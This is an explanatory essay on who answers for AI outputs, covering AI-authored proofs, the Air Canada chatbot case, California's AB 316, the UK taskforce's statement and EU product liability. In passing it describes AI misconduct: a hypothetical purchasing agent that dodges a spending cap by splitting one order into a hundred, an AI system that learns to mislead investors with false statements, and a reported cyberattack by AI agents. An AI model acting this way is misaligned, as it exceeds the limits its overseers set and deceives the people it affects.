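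OpenAI consulted AGMAI and followed part of its advice. It published figures on how many problems the model had attempted and promised to fund workshops on the major results. But AGMAI also wanted labs to deposit their results in a repository that no lab controls, and OpenAI used its own page on GitHub, a code-sharing site, while it looked into alternatives. The company was therefore author, publisher and editor, so no outside editor could have retracted the papers if it had refused to accept that there was a sign error. Mathematicians could still have complained in public, as some did. According to 金融界, a campaign group of professional mathematicians called the release a display of power and urged colleagues to stop working with OpenAI.

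### The paper signed by Claude

On 2 December Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by its model Claude, that settles the invariant subspace problem. The problem concerns Hilbert spaces, which can have infinitely many dimensions but still have lengths and angles, as ordinary space does. The question was whether every bounded linear operator, a well-behaved rule for moving the points of such a space, must map some smaller closed subspace other than the zero point into itself. Claude constructed an operator that doesn't. Antipov (2026), in *5 страниц против столетия исследований*, reported the next day that the proof had passed a computer check.

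According to an outside audit, Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026), Anthropic credited the paper and its formal proof to Claude, while Anthropic's researchers read the argument, confirmed it and improved the presentation. By 6 December nobody had reported an error, so it was not yet known who would correct one. In practice it would have to be Anthropic, which controls the repository that holds the paper.

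COPE's rule forbids this byline, but it binds only journals that adopt it. Preprint servers have similar rules. arXiv, the main one for mathematics, announced in January 2023 that authors should not list AI tools as authors and that everyone who signs a paper takes full responsibility for its contents, however they produced them. Anthropic, like OpenAI, posted its work on GitHub, where no editor vets the byline.

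Journal review of the paper was still pending on 6 December. A journal that follows COPE would have to ask for different authors, and it isn't clear who they could be. Anthropic's researchers can answer for the paper, since they have read and confirmed it. But under ICMJE's criteria an author must also have contributed substantially to the work itself, and editing doesn't count. Mathematics journals don't have to apply criteria written for medicine, and they may decide that checking a proof is a sufficient contribution. Taken literally, though, the criteria mean that a paper no human conceived has no eligible author, just as DABUS's container had no inventor. The journal would then reject the paper, but the theorem would still be publicly available on GitHub.

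Someone else can also supply the human understanding. The mathematician Cătălin Badea didn't discover Claude's construction, but he has published a step-by-step explanation of it, so a person can now take questions about how it works.

### Whether a checked proof needs anyone to vouch for it

One could argue that none of this matters for a proof that a computer has verified. Claude's proof is written in Lean, a language in which a program checks every logical step. *Go Check Yourself* reports that the proof was rebuilt from its source files, that three separate checkers accepted it, and that it relies on only three standard axioms. Anyone with the same software can repeat these checks. Readers normally trust an author partly because they can't check everything themselves. Here they can, so it makes no difference whether the author is honest, careful or human.

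This is a good argument as far as the logic goes. A complete Lean proof would not have passed with a sign error in it, so the three manuscripts that OpenAI withdrew presumably had none. (The company supplied Lean versions of many of its proofs, but not all.)

However, the checker only confirms that the proof establishes the statement in the file. Somebody still has to make sure that this is the statement mathematicians care about. In the 1980s Per Enflo and Charles Read constructed operators without invariant subspaces on certain Banach spaces, a broader class than Hilbert spaces in which angles may not be defined. If Claude's file had said "Banach" instead of "Hilbert", the checkers would still have accepted it, but the result would have been about forty years old. The auditors therefore unpacked every definition to confirm that the file was about Hilbert spaces. They also deleted the requirement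 that the subspace be closed, without which the statement is false, and confirmed that the proof then failed.

The auditors weren't the authors, which partly supports the objection. The theorem needed a competent check, regardless of whose name was on the paper. But nobody was obliged to do that check. A famous problem attracts volunteers within days, but the five-hundredth of 722 manuscripts may attract none. An answerable author has to do the check even if nobody volunteers.

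A proof checker also misses much of what can go wrong in a paper. OpenAI's 14 revisions included clearer assumptions and an updated citation as well as repairs to proofs. AGMAI wants labs to search the literature and credit whoever first had an idea, even if the model found it independently, and formal verification cannot show whether a lab has done this. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), by 32 mathematicians, concluded that formal proof "should supplement existing mathematical practice", with experts in each subject guiding the work.

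Mathematics is also where the objection is strongest. No program can tell from the published report of a drug trial whether the patients existed, so readers depend on somebody who can produce the records. Most of what AI agents do is more like a drug trial than a mathematical proof. If an agent refunds a customer, the log may prove that the money was sent, but someone still has to find out whether the customer was owed it.

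## Air Canada and California: "the AI did it" as a defence

Thaler hoped to get a patent by telling patent offices that DABUS had worked alone. A company whose AI system has harmed someone may want to make the same claim to avoid paying damages. Air Canada came close to making that argument in a small-claims case about a bereavement fare, and lost. California has since banned the defence by statute.

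### The bereavement fare

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked the site's chatbot about the airline's bereavement discount. According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduced rate by submitting a refund form "within 90 days of the date your ticket was issued". The reply linked to another page where the airline stated that it did not accept such claims after the trip.

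Moffatt paid 794.98 Canadian dollars for a ticket to Toronto and later $845.38 for a ticket back. An Air Canada employee had said by phone that the reduced fare would be about $380 each way. Moffatt applied for the refund on 17 November, and months of emails followed. In February 2023 a representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but pointed out the link to the correct policy. The airline offered a $200 coupon, which Moffatt did not accept.

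Moffatt then took the claim to the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims in British Columbia, without a lawyer. Christopher Rivers, the tribunal member who decided the case, treated the claim as one of negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that it had negligently made a misleading statement, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result.

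### Why the airline lost

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Rivers wrote that the airline was "in effect" suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission".

The best-known version of Air Canada's argument, that its chatbot was a separate legal entity, is the tribunal's interpretation, though later accounts have blurred this. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316* (2025), an analysis for California's legislators, reproduces a BBC article that attributes the claim to the airline itself. Air Canada actually put the chatbot in the same category as its human staff. That argument is hardly better, since companies are routinely liable for what their employees tell customers.

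Rivers answered that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site, whether it came from a chatbot or an ordinary page. He therefore didn't have to consider how autonomous the chatbot was. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the software, which may have been simple, since Moffatt used it almost three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

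The link did not excuse the airline either. Rivers saw no reason why a customer should trust one part of the website more than another, or check one part against another. Air Canada also relied on the terms of its tariff, the contract that governs its tickets, but had not given the tribunal the relevant part.

Rivers found Air Canada negligent because it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, but he did not discuss how the airline had built or tested it, or how much care would have been enough. A company with records of careful testing might do better, because a negligence claim still requires fault.

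Rivers calculated that the two discounted flights would have cost $979.48 with taxes and charges. He subtracted this from the $1,630.36 he thought Moffatt had paid, which left $650.88 in damages. With $36.14 in interest and $125 in fees, Air Canada had to pay $812.02. (The two tickets actually add up to $1,640.36, so the award seems to be $10 too low.)

The tribunal's decisions do not bind courts, so the case is weak as formal precedent. It still gives some support to the idea that a firm should answer for what its AI system tells people. But Rivers based the airline's duty on its commercial relationship with a customer, not on the chatbot's lack of legal personality, and he did not need to identify a human who had written or approved the chatbot's answer.

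### California's statute, clause by clause

California's legislative committees cited the Air Canada case in their analyses of Assembly Bill 316, introduced by Maggy Krell, a Democrat from Sacramento. The governor signed the bill in October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Krell called it a "simple but powerful guardrail" in her office's statement, *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm*. The whole law is California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, which has three subsections.

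Subsection (a) defines artificial intelligence as a machine-based system, with any level of autonomy, that infers from its input how to generate outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316* (2025), the definition covers everything from search engines to the most advanced models.

Under subsection (b), a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". An early draft from the California Legislature mentioned only defendants who had developed or used the AI. Adding "modified" makes clear that the rule also covers a firm that adapts somebody else's model. There is no exception for small businesses or private users.

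Under subsection (c), the defendant may still raise any other affirmative defence, "including evidence relevant to causation or foreseeability". An affirmative defence is a reason the defendant should not be liable even if the plaintiff's allegations are true. The defendant may also present evidence of comparative fault, meaning that someone else's carelessness contributed to the harm.

In negligence law, a defendant can argue that an independent cause broke the link between their carelessness and the injury. For example, if a builder leaves a hole in the pavement and a stranger deliberately pushes a pedestrian into it, the builder can argue that the stranger's act was such a cause. AB 316 stops defendants from treating an AI system's decision as an independent cause of this kind, according to the California State Assembly's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025), the final analysis of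 the bill.

This makes sense because the pedestrian can at least sue the stranger. The Children's Advocacy Institute's *Request for Signature* (2025), a letter to the governor from the bill's co-sponsor, points out that AI has no bank account or liability insurance. It compares the defendant to the negligent owner of a dangerous dog who tries to blame the dog.

### A ban on an untested defence

The California State Assembly acknowledged that the bill was "largely preemptive" because no court had tested the defence. The Senate Judiciary Committee knew of no defendant who had used it successfully, and cited only Air Canada as having tried. The law firm Baker Botts nevertheless describes it as a defence that some AI developers have tried. The sponsors did not want to wait for the courts to reject it, which they feared could take decades.

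Industry groups objected to the bill. TechNet, which represents technology executives, warned that it could impose strict liability by excluding arguments about foreseeability, careful design and user error. The Chamber of Progress complained that legislators were restricting defences before anyone had settled when plaintiffs could sue. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection replied that the bill "does not alter the basis for liability" and only removed a theoretical defence that would probably fail anyway.

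TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce had a better objection. They accepted the bill's aim but worried that a court might read it as excluding any evidence about an AI system, even evidence relevant to causation, foreseeability or other people's fault. The worry was reasonable, because the bill did not yet have subsection (c). The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025) records that the Senate amended the bill on 2 September 2025 to clarify which defences and evidence remained available. The new subsection follows the objection almost word for word, and the Children's Advocacy Institute told the governor that the amendments had removed the opposition.

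The amendment made the bill fairer but left an awkward boundary between two defences. A defendant may not argue that the agent acted autonomously but may still argue that nobody could have foreseen what it would do, and a competent lawyer can often recast the first argument as the second.

The Assembly's final analysis conflicts with the amended bill. It describes unforeseeability as a contention that the bill "seeks to foreclose", but the amended text expressly allows evidence about it. The privacy committee had already quoted that passage of the analysis in May, before the amendment. A court would presumably follow the text. On that reading, autonomy is no excuse by itself, but a defendant can still use evidence of how the system behaved to show that the harm was unforeseeable.

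No ruling is known to have applied section 1714.46. The section could come up in twelve lawsuits over psychological harm from ChatGPT. A San Francisco court coordinated these lawsuits in February 2026, as the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) describes. The court might first have to decide whether the section applies to events before 2026.

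In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over a cyberattack by the company's AI agents. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* dismisses talk of "rogue" AI and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". With the autonomy defence gone, the two sides in such cases will probably disagree about whether the harm was foreseeable.

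### What the statute leaves out

AB 316 creates no new ground for suing anyone, and, as the Senate Judiciary Committee noted, plaintiffs must still prove every element of their claims. Krell therefore overstated the bill's effect in writing that it "ensures that there is a legal entity held to account". The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy supported the bill but said the state also needed a real system of AI liability.

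The statute also doesn't require anyone to register an AI agent, insure it, or name a person responsible for it before using it. The sponsor saw this as an advantage because the bill promotes safety "without a government program". But this means that someone harmed by an unidentified agent has to find out who built or used it before they can rely on the statute.

AB 316 is almost the reverse of the patent rules, which require a person to be named in advance but don't make that person liable for harm as a result. It doesn't require anyone to be named, and it matters only once somebody has been harmed.

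### Sixty thousand rose bushes

Suppose a garden centre pays a purchasing service to order its plants. The service uses an AI agent, which a software firm adapted from a developer's general-purpose model. The garden centre needs 600 rose bushes at $10 each. The agent finds a news story about a coming shortage and orders 60,000, and the supplier charges the garden centre $600,000.

The garden centre keeps the 600 bushes it wanted, worth $6,000, and resells what it can of the rest for $194,000 before the others die. It has lost $400,000, and it sues all three firms in California for negligence. (Californian courts often reject negligence claims for purely financial losses, particularly where the parties have no contract with each other, so assume that the judge allows these.)

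Subsection (b) stops all three firms from avoiding liability by blaming the agent. The developer can't plead that its model chose the quantity autonomously. The software firm can't plead that the agent's decision broke the link between its work and the loss. The purchasing service can't plead that it is blameless because the agent placed the order without asking.

The firms still have better arguments under subsection (c). The developer can use its test results to argue that nobody could have foreseen a news story multiplying an order by a hundred. The software firm can show that the purchasing service switched off the approval step for large orders. The service can reply that the software firm should have set a spending limit. All three can point to a confirmation email that the garden centre ignored for two days before the bushes left the nursery. If a fault in the supplier's website turned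 out to have added two zeros to a correct order, they could argue that the agent hadn't caused the loss.

Suppose the jury learns that the developer had in fact seen inflated orders in its tests and told nobody. It might divide the fault like this:

| Party | Mistake | Share of fault | Share of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Kept quiet about the inflated orders in its tests | 20% | $80,000 |
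| Software firm | Set no spending limit | 40% | $160,000 |
| Purchasing service | Switched off the approval step | 30% | $120,000 |
| Garden centre | Ignored the confirmation email | 10% | $40,000 |

There is no formula for these percentages, and another jury might choose quite different ones. The agent gets no share. Subsection (c) allows evidence about the fault of another "person or entity", but subsection (b) would presumably stop a lawyer from describing the agent as an entity.

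The garden centre bears its own 10% and can recover $360,000. If the software firm has gone bankrupt, how much the garden centre gets depends on whether the firms are jointly liable, which would let it collect the full amount from any of them. California generally keeps joint liability for financial losses, so the developer and the purchasing service would have to cover the software firm's $160,000. If each firm owed only its own share, the garden centre would get $200,000. AB 316 doesn't affect joint liability, which may matter more to the garden centre than the ban on the autonomy defence.

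Now suppose that all three firms were careful. The developer tested the agent thoroughly and found no problems, the software firm capped each order at $10,000, and the purchasing service kept the approval step for anything larger. The agent got round the cap by placing a hundred orders of $6,000 each. If the jury decides that no reasonable firm would have foreseen this, all three win without pleading that the agent was autonomous. Unless its contract with the purchasing service covers the loss, the garden centre gets nothing, and AB 316 has not closed the liability gap. Firms will probably find it harder to call such behaviour unforeseeable as more agents are caught working around their limits.

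### Whose purchase is it?

Amazon had obtained an order barring the AI company Perplexity's shopping assistant from its website, but the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted the order on 4 August 2026. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the judges held Amazon was unlikely to win under the federal and Californian computer-fraud laws because the user, not Perplexity, had "accessed" Amazon's computers.

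The assistant took screenshots of the user's browser and sent them to Perplexity's servers, which returned instructions for navigating the site. The court observed that the assistant "cannot operate wholly independently", since it relied on both the user and the servers (quoted by the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026). The case went back to the lower court (McCarthy, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, 2026). In September the Ninth Circuit left its ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

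By this reasoning, the purchasing service, not the developer, visited the rose supplier's website. But the ruling is about the meaning of "access" in computer-fraud law. It doesn't decide who was careless, and a developer that concealed a known defect could still bear part of the garden centre's loss. AB 316 is more useful to the garden centre here because it applies to both the developer and the user.

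### State laws that deny AI personality

Some American states have passed or proposed laws that adopt the first step of the wider argument. Utah Code's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024) bars government bodies from granting or recognising legal personality for AI. The ban also covers land, bodies of water, weather, plants and nonhuman animals. Utah Code defines personhood to cover the rights and obligations of companies as well as those of human beings. The section doesn't assign liability for what an AI system does.

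That is less surprising given where the law came from. Debele's *Utah Advances Anti-Rights of Nature Bill with Implications for Artificial Intelligence* describes it as part of a campaign against giving legal rights to rivers and other parts of nature, which Florida, Ohio and Idaho had already joined. Idaho's 2022 statute also denies personality to AI, animals and "environmental elements", and likewise names no liable party. The Missouri House of Representatives' *HB 721* summarises a bill with much the same list as Utah's and no mention of liability.

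These lists show that the wider argument is missing a step, because denying something legal personality doesn't make anyone else liable for the harm it causes. Utah denies personality to the weather, but nobody concludes that someone must be liable for storm damage. A dog isn't a legal person either, and its owner may have to pay when it bites, but only because a separate rule makes owners liable. An AI system's lack of personality explains why a victim can't sue the system, but another rule is needed before the victim can sue somebody else.

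Utah has such a rule for one kind of case. Another 2024 Utah act creates liability for uses of AI that breach consumer protection law and aren't properly disclosed. Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in 2025, would go much further and combine the two kinds of rule. It would deny AI systems legal personality, make owners or users responsible for harm the systems cause, and leave developers liable for defects.

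## English law on AI harm: no liability through the machine

English law has many rules that make people pay for harm they did not personally cause, and most of them are much older than AI. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce published its Legal Statement on how the existing rules apply to AI systems. The Statement deals with harm that nobody meant to cause, and its main conclusion is that English law can handle most such cases without a special liability regime for AI.

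The Statement doesn't bind courts, but it is likely to influence them. Fountain Court's *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026) reports that the taskforce has the support of the Ministry of Justice. Sir Geoffrey Vos, the Master of the Rolls and the senior judge in charge of civil justice, chairs the taskforce. English judges have adopted its earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts, according to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?*. Very few claims over AI harm have reached the English courts, so a judge who gets one will probably read the Statement early on. However, the taskforce exists to promote the use of English law for new technology, which gave it some reason to find the law adequate.

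Two of Thaler's lawyers worked on the Statement, Turner as a drafter and Abbott in the expert group, but it does not continue the DABUS litigation. Whittaker's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* lists intellectual property among the subjects the drafters expressly excluded. Working on the Statement did not require Turner and Abbott to abandon their position in that litigation, since Thaler's lawyers never claimed that DABUS was a person.

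### No vicarious liability for an AI system

Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) sets out the taskforce's reasoning. An AI system has no legal personality, so it cannot be liable for anything. Vicarious liability requires another person who is liable, so nobody can be vicariously liable for what an AI system does.

An AI agent that controls a property company's heating might let the pipes freeze and flood a bakery. If a human caretaker had carelessly turned off the heating in a cold week, the company would have had to pay the baker, however carefully it had chosen and supervised the caretaker. The company isn't vicariously liable for the agent, because in law the agent has done nothing wrong. The baker has to find a person who was careless. If the employee who connected the agent should have set a minimum temperature, for example, that employee was negligent and the company is vicariously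 liable.

The baker might then get the same money from the same company, but would first have to prove a mistake that would not have mattered if a caretaker had turned the dial. A firm that replaces staff with AI agents therefore avoids one kind of liability, unless another rule takes its place.

This reasoning closely resembles the British patent rulings, in which Thaler failed because DABUS had no right to pass on to him. Similarly, vicarious liability makes an employer liable for a wrong committed by an employee, and a machine that is not a person can neither hold a right nor commit a wrong.

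But the two rules affect the machine's owner in opposite ways. Thaler was refused patents because DABUS isn't a legal person, while the property company benefits from the same fact about its heating agent. Denying personality to an AI system therefore doesn't supply an answerable party, and it even stops a victim from suing the firm as the system's employer. The taskforce has to find an answerable party through contract, a person's own carelessness, or a small group of duties that lawyers call non-delegable.

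### Contract and carelessness

The taskforce expects contracts to settle most disputes between the firms that build, supply and use an AI system. For example, the property company's software supplier might promise to pay up to £100,000 for any water damage the agent causes. The company could then claim for its own ruined flat, but the baker ordinarily could not, because the baker has no contract with either firm.

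Contracts can also leave a company that builds an application on somebody else's model liable to its customers for failures, with no way to recover the cost from the model's developer. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* calls this position the "squeezed middle".

Outside contract, the usual claim is negligence. The law changes little for the person using the AI system. A radiologist owes a patient the same duty of care whether they read a scan by eye or with software. The duty is less certain further up the supply chain. The taskforce thinks the developer of a scan-reading tool may owe patients a duty if it knew, or should have known, that the tool was likely to make harmful errors that radiologists would find hard to spot.

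A developer that has previously issued updates to fix risks may also be more likely to have taken on a duty. A&O Shearman notes that this seems to penalise responsible firms. It adds that a developer that stops issuing updates runs a bigger risk, because more people may get hurt and a court may decide that it owed a duty anyway.

A professional who uses AI must act as a reasonable body of the profession would. The taskforce thinks that failing to oversee an AI system's output is likely to be negligent, and that in some circumstances failing to use AI at all could be too. These positions may conflict. The Law Commission cites research on diagnosing disease from chest X-rays in which an AI system alone was right in 92% of cases, radiologists alone in 74%, and radiologists assisted by AI in 72%. If that pattern is common, requiring a human check would give patients someone to sue but make their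 diagnoses less accurate. Expert evidence about what competent radiologists do would presumably change in time.

### The hospital and the supplier's tool

Non-delegable duties are the closest thing in the Statement to a rule that an identified firm must answer for an AI system. A party that owes such a duty can give the work to someone else but remains liable if it goes wrong. Employers owe their staff a duty of this kind to provide a safe system of work, and hospitals owe one to their patients.

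*You could be liable for not using AI* (Mandagere, 2026) describes the taskforce's example. An NHS Trust, a public body that runs hospitals, buys an AI diagnostic tool from a developer, and a defect in the tool harms a patient during treatment. Even if the Trust took all reasonable steps to keep patients safe, it can't escape liability by blaming the developer, because diagnosis is part of the care it took on. The Trust can then ask a court to make the developer contribute.

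Suppose the patient's damages are £500,000 and the court decides that the developer should bear £400,000. The patient can still collect the whole sum from the Trust. If the developer has gone bankrupt, the Trust loses the £400,000. The patient also doesn't have to work out who trained the model, adapted it or supplied the data.

This analysis was added after the public consultation. A year earlier, the Law Commission had used a similar example to show how there might be no one liable for a harm. It thought the healthcare provider would probably owe patients a duty of care, but that a patient might struggle to prove negligence if the provider had used the system as intended. It was unclear whether firms further up the supply chain owed the patient any duty. A non-delegable duty largely solves that problem, at least where the tool was defective. The outcome is less clear if the tool worked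 as designed and nobody at the Trust or the developer was careless.

The duty comes from the relationship between a hospital and its patient, not from the tool's lack of legal personality. The Trust could be liable in much the same way if it had sent the scans to an outside radiologist who misread them. Only some relationships create such a duty. The baker and the property company are just neighbours, so the baker would have to prove that somebody was careless.

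### General-purpose models

The taskforce thinks the developer of a general-purpose model is in most circumstances unlikely to be liable for unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses of it. Such a model has so many uses that a victim may find it hard to show the developer should have foreseen the one that caused the harm.

This makes some sense. If the property company's supplier connects a general model to a heating system and never tests it in cold weather, the supplier seems more at fault than the developer. But, oddly, the rule may leave a developer less exposed to liability for a model that can do almost anything than for one that only reads scans. The argument also gets weaker over time, because developers learn how people use their models. Mandagere points to *Raine v OpenAI*, a Californian lawsuit in which the claimants allege that ChatGPT encouraged a user's suicidal thoughts.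 OpenAI responds that ChatGPT advised him more than a hundred times to contact crisis services. Either way, it is foreseeable that some people will talk to a chatbot when they are in distress.

Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) reports that the taskforce compares firms whose AI systems are deliberately misused by others to a knife manufacturer, which knows that some buyers may stab people but isn't generally liable when they do. A developer or deployer would be liable for this only if the system was obviously dangerous and lacked suitable safeguards, or if the firm could and should have prevented the misuse. The more general the system, the more extreme the circumstances would have to be for the firm to be liable.

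A&O Shearman doubts the comparison between an AI model and a knife, because misuse of a model can do much more damage. It also mentions a 2021 case about a ship that was broken up in Bangladesh, where working practices are dangerous. The shipbroker had sold the ship knowing that it would probably end up there, and the Court of Appeal held that he had arguably created a source of danger and owed a duty of care. The taskforce accepts that an AI developer could be liable on a similar basis but expects such cases to be rare.

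### When the AI system makes the decision

A careless developer might argue that the AI system's own decision broke the link between the carelessness and the harm. California banned that argument by statute. The taskforce reaches nearly the same result by comparing an AI system with a child. If a nursery leaves its gate open and a four-year-old runs into the road and causes a crash, the nursery can't defend itself by saying that the child chose to run. English courts usually take this view even when the child acted deliberately.

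The taskforce concludes that a developer or deployer is "highly likely" to be liable for harm that an AI system causes autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. A careless firm is therefore unlikely to escape liability just because the system made the decision. But liability isn't automatic, because the taskforce also accepts that, outside product liability, a victim who can't prove fault generally gets nothing.

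Lawyers have read this part of the Statement differently. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* takes it to mean that developers of more autonomous systems are more likely to be liable. A&O Shearman reports that the taskforce acknowledged courts may find it difficult to hold AI providers liable at higher levels of autonomy unless the law develops. Both could be true. A firm that lets an agent run unsupervised has more reason to expect trouble and take precautions, but if the agent does something strange after thousands of its own decisions, it may be hard to identify what precaution the firm missed.

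Victims also have to prove that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's carelessness. This is difficult if nobody can explain why the system acted as it did. The taskforce suggests several ways in which courts could help:

- If the defendant should have kept records and didn't, the court can be generous towards the victim's evidence and critical of the defendant's.
- Experts can rerun the system with different inputs or safeguards and see whether the result changes.
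- If several parties were careless and their combined carelessness caused the harm, each may be liable for having contributed materially to it, even if no one can show that its own mistake was decisive.
- If science can't establish the cause at all, it may be enough that the defendant materially increased the risk. The House of Lords did this in *Fairchild*, a 2002 case about workers exposed to asbestos, but courts have not extended it beyond personal injury.

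The second suggestion offers an advantage over cases about human error, because no one can put a person back in the same situation fifty times. But it requires access to the system. The Law Commission warned that a victim may need expensive experts, and that the developer may refuse to hand over technical details because they are trade secrets.

These methods help a victim to show that somebody's carelessness caused the harm. They don't help if everybody was careful.

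### False statements by chatbots

The taskforce would probably have decided the Air Canada chatbot case the same way as the Canadian tribunal. If a business presents its chatbot as authorised to communicate on its behalf, a court is likely to treat the chatbot's statements as the business's own. The developer of the underlying model is unlikely to count as having told the customer anything.

The taskforce is more favourable than the tribunal to businesses that warn users. If a provider clearly labels output as AI-generated and unreviewed, a court may be less likely to treat it as the provider's own statement. The provider might still be answerable for implying that it had built and tested the chatbot properly. But an airline could hardly rely on such a label if it also wanted customers to use the chatbot to check fares.

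Deceit is harder to prove because it depends on a human state of mind. The developer or user must have intended the system to produce a false statement, or been reckless about whether the statement was true, and must have intended someone to believe it. The developer or user need not have read the particular message.

Having no human involved may protect a company from a claim for deceit, but it can make the company's position worse in a claim for defamation. The taskforce thinks that a person publishes a defamatory statement if they participated in or authorised its publication, which will often cover a business that uses AI to publish content. Whittaker notes that several common defences won't be available for statements that an AI system wrote and no human reviewed.

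### The Law Commission's liability gaps

In its July 2025 discussion paper, the Law Commission was less confident than the taskforce and was mainly concerned about liability gaps. Michael Workman, the lead lawyer on the paper, later joined the taskforce's expert group.

In one of the Commission's examples, a company uses an AI system to write to investors. The system learns that it can persuade more people to invest by making false statements about the company's products, and does so. No employee reads the messages before they go out. Under the Financial Services Act 2012 it is a crime to make such statements knowingly or recklessly. The system can't commit the crime, and the company didn't know about the statements. If the company had tested the system well and thought the risk was remote, it may not have been reckless either, in which case nobody has committed this offence even though investors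 were misled.

The Statement wouldn't fill that gap, because it covers only private law. The investors might still be able to sue for negligent misstatement, since the system wrote on the company's behalf. But they would have to show that the company was careless, and the same evidence of thorough testing would count against them.

The Commission also considers a case in which everyone behaved reasonably. A developer tests its system fully but misses a bias in the training data, and a professional who has no reason to suspect a problem follows the system's advice. The taskforce largely agrees with the Commission about the outcome. In a phrase quoted by Freshfields, without fault "the risk of harm lies where it falls", so the victim bears it. The taskforce is right that English law has an answer to such cases, but the answer may be that nobody has to compensate the victim.

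It is harder to say whether that is acceptable. The Commission argues that plenty of harm without AI goes uncompensated too. The best argument against accepting it is that harm once caused by carelessness may, with AI, happen without anyone being at fault. The caretaker who turned off the heating would have been negligent. If an AI agent turns it off and its makers and users were careful, the baker suffers the same damage but has no claim.

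The taskforce also relies on judges' ability to adapt the law case by case, as they have before. In *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932), the House of Lords held that a manufacturer could be liable to a woman with whom it had no contract, after she found a snail in her ginger beer. But the Law Commission points out that strict liability for defective products came some 50 years later. Judges can also develop the law only when somebody brings a case, and victims who lose before the law changes don't benefit. *Clearer guidance needed on AI harms* (Cross, 2026) reports that the Law Society, which represents solicitors in England and Wales, welcomed the taskforce's project in March 2026 but wanted more clarity about liability.

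Some scholars go further than the Commission. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) reports that many of them think developers and deployers should not be liable for harm caused by AI agents, because they assume that AI is uniquely disruptive. The taskforce's work helps correct that assumption, because most of its examples involve a familiar kind of failure, in which a person did not test, supervise or check something.

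### Making the AI system a person

An AI system can't be liable, but a legislature could change that by making it a legal person. The Law Commission calls this a "potentially radical option" and doesn't recommend it. Legal personality could fill liability gaps, and it could encourage innovation by separating developers from their systems' liabilities. It might also encourage AI systems to behave safely to avoid liability of their own.

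But separating developers from liability is also the main objection to making an AI a legal person, because victims may be left with nobody who can pay their damages. Suppose the heating agent were a legal person with £1,000 in its account, and the flood did £80,000 of damage. The baker could win a claim against the agent but recover only £1,000. If the agent's legal personality also protected the property company from liability, the baker would be worse off than under the present law.

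A legislature could require every such agent to hold enough money or insurance to pay claims. The Commission mentions the complexity of letting AI systems hold assets as another reason not to give them legal personality. Requiring the property company to buy the insurance seems simpler, since the agent wouldn't need to be a legal person.

Holding an AI system liable could make it behave more safely only if it would respond to the threat of being sued. Perhaps some systems would, but a developer can train a system to avoid causing harm without giving it money to lose.

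A better argument for personality follows from the taskforce's own reasoning. If an agent could commit a wrong, courts might hold the company that runs it vicariously liable, as they do with an employee. The baker could then sue the property company without finding a careless human. This would work only if the legislature gave the agent duties as well as rights, and courts accepted that running an agent is enough like employing someone. Courts would also have to decide how careful an agent should be. The Commission asks whether a human professional is the right comparison for a system that may be much better than people at some tasks and worse at others.

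Legislators would also have to choose which systems qualify. The Commission thinks a spam filter obviously shouldn't, and reports suggestions that the test should be a system's autonomy, awareness or intentionality. In 2025 it doubted that any existing system was advanced enough. AI agents have become far more capable since then, but legislators would still have to decide who would fund them and what would count as punishing one.

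Companies offer a partial model, because they are legal persons whose owners usually don't have to pay the company's debts. In return, English law requires a company to register, file accounts, and disclose its directors and the people who control it, including anyone with more than 25% of the shares. The Commission expects that AI systems with owners would need something similar. Giving an AI system legal personality would therefore probably mean naming the people behind it on a public register, which the law doesn't generally require now.

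## European product liability and British self-driving cars: a firm designated in advance

A legislature can make somebody answer for an AI system without making the system a legal person. It can choose a firm in advance and set out what that firm must do or pay if something goes wrong. The European Union has done this for defective products, which now include software, and Britain has done it for self-driving cars. Of the laws discussed so far, these come closest to the conclusion of the argument built on DABUS, that every output of an AI agent needs a named human or firm to answer for it.

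### Software as a product

The EU's 1985 product liability rules left it unclear whether software was a product. The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), numbered 2024/2853, removes that doubt for products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. It covers software, including AI systems, whether it runs on a laptop or a distant server, and treats the developer as the manufacturer. Information is not a product, so these rules make nobody liable for a bad recipe in an e-book. It is less clear how a court would treat a chatbot that writes out a dangerous recipe, since the recipe is information but a product generated it.

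The injured person must prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them, but not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. In judging this, a court considers any ability of the product to keep learning after its sale. The preamble adds that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for harm that behaviour causes.

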